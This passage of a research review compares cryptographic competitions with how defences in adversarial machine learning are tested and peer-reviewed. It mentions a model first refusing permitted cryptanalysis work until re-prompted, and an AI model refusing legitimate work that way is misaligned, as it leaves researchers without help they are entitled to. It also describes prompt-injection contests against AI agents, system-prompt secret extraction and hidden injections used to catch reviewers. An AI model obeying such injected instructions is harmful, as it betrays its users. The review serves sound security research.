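The Attacker Moves Second appeared later the same year. AutoPI cites another such test, in which full-access adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested, and AutoDojo followed in 2026. Such work continued, contrary to the prediction, but the concern about resources was reasonable. The Attacker Moves Second had 14 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few university groups could put together a similar effort.

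The resources needed for an attack don't fully explain why so few researchers try to break published defences. Attacking image classifiers takes few resources, and Carlini estimated in 2024 that hundreds or even thousands of people could do it. He had broken over 30 published defences himself and was surprised that dozens of others weren't racing to do the same. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defence at a top security conference before he did.

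AI agents may help with both problems, since they are cheaper than experts and don't need an incentive. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce images that defeat a defence, given its paper and code. The test has 51 versions of defences from published papers and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean exercises for students. In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. In the final version, several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

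Attacks on some of these defences had already been published, and the models may have seen them during training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because the agents did hardly better even when given the attack paper. The agents did better on the exercises than on the published defences, which suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty.

Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on this test, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that said adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That claim no longer holds in general. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now develop better attack methods than existing ones, largely on their own, and argues that every new defence should at least face such automated testing. The 37% comes from models now well out of date, so current agents would probably do considerably better.

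Automation makes attacks easier for criminals as well as testers, so a defence whose only merit is that it takes an expert a few days to break will lose most of its value. Testers also need code that runs. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with code for their benchmark, but after a few hours of work on each, they could get the code from only 46 to run. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

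## Public competitions, standards and leaderboards

AES has a long record of failed attacks partly because it won a public competition. In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a successor to DES, whose 56-bit keys had become too short, and in September it invited anyone in the world to propose one. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) describes the rules and the outcome. Each entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The winning design had to be public and free for everyone to use.

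In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 ciphers from twelve countries and asked the public to attack them. Entrants had reason to join in, since a break removed a rival and made a good paper. Designers of two other entries, Serpent and Twofish, helped to break MAGENTA, and a designer of Rijndael helped to break LOKI97. By the end of the first round, there were major attacks on five of the 15 (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round*). One attack on MAGENTA needed about 2⁶⁴ chosen plaintexts, which are blocks that the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt. That is about 18 quintillion blocks, too many for the attack to be practical, but it still counted heavily against the cipher. NIST dropped all five, which were also among the slowest.

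In August 1999 NIST named five finalists, and researchers studied them for nine more months. NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000 and announced the finished standard in December 2001. It had considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided against it because many of the criteria were subjective and people didn't agree on how to weigh them.

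### Partial breaks and safety margins

All five finalists encrypt a block by repeating similar operations many times. Each repetition is called a round, and Rijndael has ten rounds with 128-bit keys. A researcher who can't break the whole cipher can attack a version with fewer rounds. The cipher's safety margin is the difference between its full number of rounds and the largest number that any attack has broken.

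| Finalist | Rounds | Most rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 in its core | 11 | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael (128-bit keys) | 10 | 7 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

Rijndael looks like one of the weaker finalists here, but NIST had several reasons not to rely on the count. Rounds are hard to compare between ciphers. MARS, for example, has 16 simpler rounds around its core, and attacks that left those in place reached only 5 core rounds. Ciphers that are easy to study also do worse on this count. Rijndael's designers had published an attack on six rounds, which gave others a starting point. A more unusual design may have a large margin only because nobody has learned to attack it yet.

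Some people asked NIST to add rounds to Rijndael. NIST declined, partly because people disagreed on how many to add and partly because the speed tests would no longer have applied. Serpent's designers had used twice as many rounds as they thought necessary, and their cipher was relatively slow.

Rijndael's security margin has held up well. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks at about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, which a laptop can do in a moment, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, and attacks had already reached seven rounds in 2000.

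The best-known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is by Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, who showed in 2011 how to find a key in about 2¹²⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Carlini's rule is that cryptographers would call AES broken at 2¹²⁷, but AES is still the standard, so the rule is too strict as a description of what cryptographers do. The attack essentially tests every key with slightly less work, so there is no obvious way to turn it into a much faster one.

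### SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK

NIST used the same method to choose encryption and signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers, with less reassuring results. It began with 69 candidates in December 2017, and kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Researchers broke two of the 15 in 2022.

Rainbow was one of the three finalists for digital signatures. Its designers proposed it in 2005 as a more efficient version of an older scheme called UOV. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve a large system of quadratic equations. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed how to find the secret key of the smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

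SIKE was a method for agreeing on keys that used maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022, NIST chose it and three other schemes for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, researchers in Leuven, published an attack that found a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew. Larger keys could not have made SIKE secure, although they could have done so for Rainbow while making it less efficient.

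The third case comes from a separate competition for additional signature schemes. NIST accepted 40 entries in July 2023, then cut them to 14 and, in May 2026, to nine. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine. Its designers disguised a very simple lattice, and an attacker has to undo the disguise.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of HAWK's lattice could shrink the problem to at most half its dimension. The work needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the dimension, so this would halve HAWK's bits of security. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry until Claude Mythos Preview found one. It worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert on lattices. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas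 and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use this symmetry to find a HAWK-512 key by looking for the shortest vectors in lattices of 257 dimensions.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated work an attack takes before and after. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version of HAWK that the designers had published as a target for attacks.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
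| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's program should find a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The attack is still impractical against the two versions meant for real use, although it lowered their exponents by an estimated 28% and 37%. The HAWK team nevertheless withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the parameters would have restored the security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

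### Did the process fail?

Anthropic described the attack as research "working as intended", because the purpose of a competition is to find weaknesses before people depend on a scheme. The record mostly supports this. Fluri and colleagues found published practical attacks on 47 of 182 losing candidates from four NIST competitions. Of these, only SIKE had got past the second round, although this count leaves out Rainbow. None of the three late failures became a standard.

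But the timing was partly luck. Beullens published his attack about five months before NIST announced its first choices. SIKE was broken less than four weeks after NIST advanced it, and HAWK less than eleven weeks after. Reviewers foresaw none of these breaks. At least two of the 15 schemes that survived two rounds of the post-quantum process were broken within the next two years or so, which suggests that surviving two rounds was decent but far from conclusive evidence of security.

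The designers of Rainbow and HAWK had also both given up security margin for efficiency. UOV, the slower scheme that Rainbow was supposed to improve on, is still a candidate, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that his team went "one step too far", and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. NIST's rules encouraged this trade-off, because a new lattice scheme had to perform much better than the existing standards to be worth adding, as Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) notes. A competition that rewards speed will attract designs with thin margins, so the organisers have to judge how much margin is enough, as NIST did with Rijndael.

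### When attacks become cheap

Ten years without a break is evidence of a scheme's security only to the extent that capable people tried to break it. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that much of cryptography has relied on a "scarcity of human attention". In their view, the best analysts concentrated on a few standards such as AES and left many other schemes under-analysed.

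In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green says that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He also points out that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics; Claude had applied the known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it.

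Ducas is less impressed, because earlier work had already pointed in the right direction and a human reached similar results later that week. Knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find, so the human result is hard to interpret. But if the last step was that small, Ducas's objection supports Green. It would mean that reviewers missed the attack on HAWK for two years mainly because nobody had spent enough time on the right idea.

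Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models on 191 attack tasks, most of them drawn from past competition entries. (Three of the eight authors work for Anthropic, which made three of the models.) The models had to submit a program that wins a formal security game, so nobody had to judge whether an attack was convincing. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Some of these successes may come from memorized attacks, but the transcripts show that the models often took a different route from the published one.

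The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently found a way to recover the key of the SpoC cipher, and one found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI encryption scheme. Many of these schemes had left their competitions early and received little attention afterwards, so they were relatively easy targets.

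Attacks on weakened versions can be cheaper still. Liu and colleagues report thirteen practical results on reduced versions of Keccak (the design behind the hash standard SHA-3) and of hash functions built from AES. One of them solved a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. Together, the results cost less than $1,000 in model fees, not counting the cost of the computers that ran the attacks.

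Years without a break are now weak evidence that a neglected scheme is secure, because an afternoon of machine analysis may exceed all the scrutiny it ever had. AES is in a better position. Claude at first refused to work on it, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After several prompts from a researcher, it generated about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) and sped up an impractical attack on seven rounds of AES. It also made an attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds practical. These modest gains from a large effort suggest that the security margins chosen in the 1990s were sound. Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

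A well-documented failure by a strong model to break a candidate could therefore replace some of the waiting, which is why it matters that CIRG has asked companies to report their failed attacks and the effort behind them. But such evidence dates quickly, because a candidate that resists one model also has to withstand the next. The quantum algorithm for structured lattices came only four months after the HAWK attack and was found by a newer internal model.

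Checking the results also takes time. Anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it produces a working key. The attack on seven-round AES is too slow to run, so someone has to check the argument instead. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Machine learning researchers have a public ranking of defences for image classifiers, called RobustBench, though nobody selects a standard defence. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched it in 2020. Its best-known table uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the standard attacker, who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

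The score comes from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published earlier that year:

- Two attacks follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, so a tester can't weaken them by choosing it badly.
- One looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- One ignores the gradient and tries random square patches of colour, keeping those that help. It can therefore expose some classifiers that merely hide their gradient.

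AutoAttack runs four attacks against a classifier and counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one scored lower than their designers had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points.

A well-known classifier from 2018 that used adversarial training scores about 44%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a much larger model and millions of artificial training images. Their classifier labels 9,368 of the 10,000 original images correctly, and AutoAttack then makes it mislabel 1,997 of those.

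Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robustness under this approach would level off at about 90%, even with far more computation. In a small test, they found that people would probably do no better, because some of the permitted changes make a tiny picture look like something else. This is a flaw in an otherwise carefully defined problem, and it means that no classifier can get a perfect score.

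RobustBench is useful mainly for catching poor evaluations, and its scores are only upper limits on robustness. It runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every entry, so a defence may resist it and still fail against an adaptive attack. The organisers reduce this problem by excluding defences that involve randomness or generally have a zero gradient, since AutoAttack may overrate them. They also lower an entry's score if somebody submits a better attack. This rule is the closest RobustBench comes to the AES competition, but it gives attackers less incentive than AES entrants had, because an entrant who broke a rival's cipher could have their own adopted as a worldwide standard.

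### Contests with live attackers

Machine learning researchers have also held contests between attackers and defenders. Researchers at Google organised one in 2017 for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Defenders submitted classifiers, attackers submitted programs that altered images, and the organisers tested the classifiers on the altered images. Of the 107 defence teams, the winner cleaned up each image before classifying it, and the runner-up combined random resizing with adversarial training.

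Both methods failed soon afterwards. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing, along with other defences, and in 2018 Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of the winner's clean-up method to 0%. The contest didn't reveal these weaknesses because entrants had to write their attack programs without knowing which defences they would face. AES entrants, by contrast, could study a rival's full design for months, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

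A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, was closer to the AES model. Each team first wrote a defence to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions, then tried to extract the other teams' secrets. Debenedetti and colleagues, who ran the contest, report that attackers got past every defence at least once. In a cryptography competition, only unbroken designs would have gone on to a second round, so none of these defences would have qualified.

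Larger contests test finished products. In 2025 Zou and colleagues let the public attack 22 AI agents in 44 simulated jobs. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Every agent failed many times.

These contests find real flaws, and companies can use the successful attacks to improve their models. But the contests build up much less evidence about a system's security than a cryptographic competition does, because participants usually can't see how the system works and the developer soon replaces it. An attack that failed on a language model two years ago is little evidence about its successor, whereas attacks that failed on AES in 2000 are still relevant because AES hasn't changed since.

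### Why did AES settle so quickly?

In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini compared cryptography with adversarial machine learning. He said that cryptographers had produced a "basically perfect" cipher in less than six years, while researchers on adversarial examples had worked for longer and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He did see progress in how well people evaluate defences, and was most surprised by certified robustness for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

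The comparison makes cryptography look slightly better than it should, because NIST's competition took almost five years but built on two decades of public research on DES. Liu and colleagues recall that this research produced differential cryptanalysis, which follows small differences between two messages through the cipher, and measurable criteria for resisting it. Rijndael's designers therefore knew the strongest attacks before they started, an advantage that the first people to defend image classifiers lacked.

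Several other differences probably matter more. A cipher's task has an exact, fixed definition, whereas a classifier has to imitate human judgement, which nobody can write down. Its designers therefore have to define the task through examples.

Cipher designers are free to choose operations that make a single changed bit affect about half of the output, so an attacker who gets close to the right key learns nothing from it. A classifier, by contrast, should usually give the same answer for similar pictures, but its answer still has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. Developers need a useful gradient to train the classifier, and attackers can follow the same gradient.

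A cipher can gain a lot of security from a little extra computation. AES uses 14 rounds with its longest keys, which takes about 40% more work than 10 rounds, while a single additional round can multiply an attacker's work by 2⁶⁰. Image classifiers have no comparably easy way to become more robust. Over six years, larger models and more data raised the best robustness score on CIFAR-10 by about 30 percentage points, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect further gains to be slow and to require a lot of computation.

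Designers can add rounds to a cipher to make it more secure, and the recipient will still recover exactly the same message. The most robust image classifiers, by contrast, still make more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended ones do.

Comparing the AES competition with the one for public-key schemes is one way to test these explanations. The same agency ran both in much the same way, with many of the same rules. But a public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the owner of the secret key, and Green notes that people have found only a handful of suitable ones, so designers have much less freedom than they do with block ciphers. Nobody has published a practical attack on any of the five AES finalists, whereas SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK, which all failed late, were public-key schemes. The sample is small, but it suggests that the unusual freedom in designing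 block ciphers contributed at least as much to AES's success as the competition did. Designers of classifiers and language models have even less freedom than designers of public-key schemes.

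## Peer review and what each field publishes

A cipher in a NIST competition gets years of attention from people who would gain by breaking it. For most published defences, a few peer reviewers spend a few weeks deciding whether to recommend the paper for publication, and nobody expects them to attack the defence. Computer scientists publish their main results more often at annual conferences than in journals, so reviewers work to a fixed deadline, and their review is usually the last formal check on a claim of security.

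### How the conferences judge a paper

The main cryptography conferences, Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt, belong to the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Authors leave their names off their submissions. Normally at least three experts review each paper, the authors respond, and a programme committee discusses it and decides whether to accept it. The main text has to fit into about 30 small pages, so long proofs often go in supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read. Many authors also post a full version in the association's online archive, where anyone can look for mistakes.

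Systems security has four leading conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. They take submissions in two rounds a year. For the second round of its 2026 conference, USENIX set a deadline of February 5 and sent early rejections on March 17. The remaining authors could respond to their reviews in April and received decisions on May 14. Some then had two weeks to satisfy a shepherd, a committee member who checks that authors make the changes the reviewers asked for. In 2025, according to USENIX, the committee could also ask for a "Major Revision".

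The three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each choose their papers once a year. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors can answer the reviews and report new results, but they can't submit a revised paper. An area chair, who oversees the reviews for a group of papers, recommends a decision based on the original version. NeurIPS expects authors to improve accepted papers afterwards. A security committee can instead make acceptance depend on a new experiment, such as a stronger attack on the paper's proposed defence, and have someone check it. *Refining the Review Cycle*, published by NeurIPS, describes a smaller change the conference tried in 2026, in which area chairs give authors a first assessment before the authors respond.

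Machine learning conferences handle far more papers than security conferences, as the table shows, but they don't decide faster. In 2026 NeurIPS took 20 weeks from the deadline to the decision, while USENIX Security took 14.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocrypt 2025 | 602 | 123 | 20% |
| NDSS 2025 | 1,311 | 211 | 16% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
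| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

The machine learning figures come from the encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Machine Learning*, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026). Both kinds of conference are still growing. NDSS accepted 265 papers in 2026, and NeurIPS accepted 7,896 in its main track, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026) in *NeurIPS 2026*.

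The acceptance rates are hard to compare directly. ICLR 2026 accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision on their merits. That figure excludes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, many of them presumably after seeing poor reviews, and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking the rules.

### Who reviews 20,000 papers?

At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. That is a reasonable load, so the harder problem is finding enough people who know the subject. NeurIPS submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the 2025 chairs say they had to rely on more self-nominated, first-time area chairs. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, likewise say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions.

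Conferences have started to punish careless reviewers who are also authors. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author of each had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. USENIX Security instead limits each author to seven submissions per round, according to a Chinese repost of its 2026 call for papers.

Some reviewers also use language models even when the rules forbid it. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban or a policy that allowed limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment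 is better evidence about the effect of the policies than about the effect of the models.

ICML caught offenders with prompt injection, a technique familiar from this literature. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* explains that the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model put particular phrases in its review. One of the 16 papers assigned to that area chair was rejected because its author had been caught this way as a reviewer. NeurIPS strictly forbids authors to use prompt injection on their reviewers.

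### Code, ethics and surveys

In artifact evaluation, a separate committee examines the code and data behind a paper. USENIX Security introduced it as an option in 2020 and has since made sharing nearly compulsory. For 2026, USENIX said it would reject an accepted paper if the authors withheld their code or data without a good reason, such as a licence or an ethical concern. For 2027, USENIX wants the artifacts three days after the paper, so reviewers can examine them before deciding. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it.

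Working code matters a lot for defences because critics need it to attack them. When Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark of defences, they couldn't get most of the published code to run. Artifact evaluation does not test whether a security claim is true. A designer's code can work correctly, running a weak attack and reproducing the accuracy given in the paper, even if the defence is useless.

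Ethics review has also become more formal. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota withdrew a paper that S&P had accepted. They had infuriated the maintainers of Linux by sending them deliberately flawed changes to see whether they would notice. USENIX Security now requires every paper to include an appendix on ethics. At NeurIPS, reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, of whom there were 641 in 2025. The ethics reviewers only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

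Systems security also has a category for papers that organise existing knowledge, which S&P has invited since 2010 under the label "SoK" (systematisation of knowledge). Reviewers judge these papers by how well they organise earlier work and don't require new results. Papernot and colleagues' 2016 survey of attacks on machine learning carries the label. In machine learning, surveys mostly go to journals, and a reviewer at a big conference may well reject one for lack of novelty. This is unfortunate for a young field whose papers don't agree on what "white-box" means, as Apruzzese and colleagues found.

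### Why security conferences publish attacks

An attack paper's main result is that an existing system or defence is insecure. Such papers used to be controversial, but they were common by 2012, when Basin and Capkun asked in *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks* which of them deserve publication.

They don't think that finding a flaw is enough. Large programs are full of flaws. One automated scan of well-run open source projects found 16,884 defects in 37.5 million lines of code, about one for every 2,200 lines. A car or a pacemaker will also predictably accept forged radio commands if its designers never included a way to check the sender. Publishing such an attack may warn the public, but researchers learn little from it, and too many warnings make people stop listening.

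Basin and Capkun argue that a good attack paper explains why the flaw arose, what resources an attack would take and when it would work. Most importantly, they think, it can correct researchers' assumptions about attackers. After Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, researchers learned to consider attackers who are legitimate users. Their other example is the car that unlocks when it receives a radio reply from its key. The designers assumed that the key must be nearby, but a thief can relay the signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. The cars could only detect relays that added more than several microseconds, and the researchers built faster ones. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the key could be a considerable distance away without the car detecting the delay. The attack led to work on protocols that time the reply to limit how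 far away the key can be.

Reviewers still seem to apply roughly this standard. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, written by one of them, says that to be accepted at a top security conference, a paper must be written as science as well as reveal an unknown vulnerability, although one badly framed paper was accepted because its vulnerabilities were so serious. Neighbouring fields have been slower to accept attack papers. *Thoughts on Offensive Security Research* (2017) says that researchers in computer architecture and systems disliked such papers and considered them "brutish and not constructive", though the author had asked only a few colleagues.

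Cryptographers publish attacks at the same conferences as new schemes. For example, Castryck and Decru presented their attack on SIKE at Eurocrypt in 2023. This gives a young cryptographer a good reason to spend a year trying to break someone else's work, since a successful attack counts as much as a new design. It also means that the reviewers of new schemes include people with experience breaking them.

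### Refutations in machine learning

Machine learning conferences publish attacks. ICML gave Athalye and colleagues a best paper award in 2018 for breaking the ICLR defences, and NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper that broke thirteen more. Both papers included general lessons about how to test a defence. Papers that only refute one earlier paper are much harder to publish.

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the big conferences should review and publish critiques of earlier papers in a separate track. They point out that a journal can force a retraction or attach a correction, whereas a conference has no permanent editors and leaves corrections to the authors. Critics are left with blog posts, social media and comment pages, which few people read and no independent expert checks.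 Researchers can then ignore criticism of their flawed paper and point out that it passed peer review.

In one of their examples, ICML 2022 gave an award to a paper claiming that developers could protect the privacy of people in a dataset by training on a small artificial dataset condensed from it. Carlini and others replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the theorem itself. Of the two, only the award-winning paper had been peer reviewed. In another case, a peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples appeared in Distill, a small online journal, and has only 2% as many citations as the original.

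Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding a deep flaw can take much longer. They would let researchers whose paper is criticised take part in reviewing the criticism. That seems fair to those researchers, but they would have an obvious interest in rejecting the criticism, so someone neutral would have to make the decision. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that most of the disputes they describe probably have another side.

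NeurIPS has since taken up parts of the idea. In 2026 it let authors label a paper "Negative Results", but warned that the bar for such papers would be high. Its *Call For Papers 2026* also invited analyses of the limitations of existing methods. The conference made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes a careful failure to reproduce a result as a genuine contribution. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* presents the track as an experiment.

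A defence can fail even when its published results can be reproduced. Someone who reruns the designers' attack on the rounding defence will get the same high accuracy the designers got, and it takes a new attack to show that the defence fails. The track welcomes studies that test the limits of a paper's claims, which could include a new attack, but a researcher with a one-line change that breaks one defence may still have no obvious place to publish it.

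Security conferences have much the same gap. Under Basin and Capkun's standard, an attack deserves publication if it teaches something new. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, complained that the thirteen defences of 2020 had failed in basically the same ways as those of 2018, with no deep new lesson. So refutations become harder to publish as a field repeats a mistake, even though each one corrects a false claim that people might rely on. A refutations track makes most sense for these repetitive cases.

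### How consistent are the reviewers?

The best evidence on the reliability of reviewing comes from NeurIPS, which has twice given a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, when the conference was still called NIPS, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each accepted a little over a fifth of its papers. Two committees that accepted 22.5% at random would disagree about 35% of papers (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the NIPS committees did better than chance, but not by much. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

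The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them. The chairs estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. The conference had grown about fivefold since the first experiment, so growth had apparently not made the decisions more arbitrary. It has more than doubled since 2021, and nobody has published a third experiment.

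Some newer problems would not have affected those results. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with insistent authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair. At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and published the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed immediately. The organisers assigned new area chairs and reset all scores to what they had been before the authors responded.

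The experiments measured agreement between committees, which does not show that their decisions were correct. Two committees can both wrongly accept a defence that hides its gradient if none of the reviewers knows to look for that.

No security conference seems to have run a comparable experiment, but Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 experienced reviewers and chairs of leading security conferences for a paper at S&P 2022. Its title begins with a remark from one of them, "Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system". The interviewees said that decisions depend a good deal on who reviews the paper, and on judgements such as novelty that reviewers interpret differently. Interviews can't measure how often this changes a decision, but the people who run these conferences clearly don't believe they have solved the problem.

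### Do security conferences catch more mistakes?

Papers with methodological pitfalls can pass review at security conferences, although machine learning researchers sometimes assume that a defence would have a harder time there because the reviewers are used to thinking about attackers. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all 72 papers centred on language models published in 2023 and 2024 at the four main systems security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Some papers tested the models' own security, and others used the models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Two researchers from a team of fifteen checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The table counts only the papers in which a pitfall was fully present, and shows how many of those papers discussed it.

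| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers | Share of 72 | Discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the internet for tampering | 3 | 4% | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks it | 8 | 11% | 5 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 15 | 21% | 7 |
| Model collapse | The model trains on text written by other models | 10 | 14% | 0 |
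| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 6% | 1 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long and the model sees only part of it | 14 | 19% | 6 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Results depend on one particular wording | 13 | 18% | 3 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Authors apply findings from one model to others | 14 | 19% | 3 |
| Model ambiguity | Readers can't tell which version of a model the authors used | 53 | 74% | 0 |

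Every paper had at least one pitfall. Evertz and colleagues also counted cases where a pitfall affected part of a paper or was likely but unproven. With these included, data leakage affected 65% of the papers, the surrogate fallacy 47% and model ambiguity 86%. The papers discussed only 15.7% of all these cases.

The missing version numbers matter because results can differ greatly between versions of a model. Evertz and colleagues hid a secret in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the next. A researcher who tested the newer version without a defence and the older one with a defence would see the success rate fall by 71%, even if the defence did nothing. For CodeLlama, a downloadable model, the rate rose from 18% to 70% when they used a heavily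 compressed copy.

Other experiments indicated how much the remaining pitfalls matter. When a fifth of the test data leaked into the training data of a program that looks for software flaws, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. About half of the vulnerable functions examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit for such programs, so a program with that limit might never process the faulty line.

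A paper with a pitfall may still be correct. A missing version number makes a result hard to repeat, but not necessarily wrong, and 27 of the 47 leakage cases were only likely, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. No matching study covers NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, which could easily do as badly or worse. Still, any reviewer could have asked for a version number, and evidently none insisted on it for the 53 papers that lacked one.

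Both machine learning and security conferences have accepted defences that were later broken. Machine learning conferences accepted the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke, and S&P, a security conference, accepted the digit classifier that Carlini broke three times in 2024. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models, including MELON, which had appeared at ICML in 2025, and DataSentinel, which had appeared at S&P the same year.

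An earlier S&P paper is more worrying because it was about how to test defences. In 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DeepSec, a software platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, to give researchers a uniform way to compare them. Carlini published a critique within days of the conference. DeepSec tested each defence with adversarial examples made for an undefended model, so it was a static evaluation. Some of the attacks and defences also contained programming errors that made them look weaker than they were.

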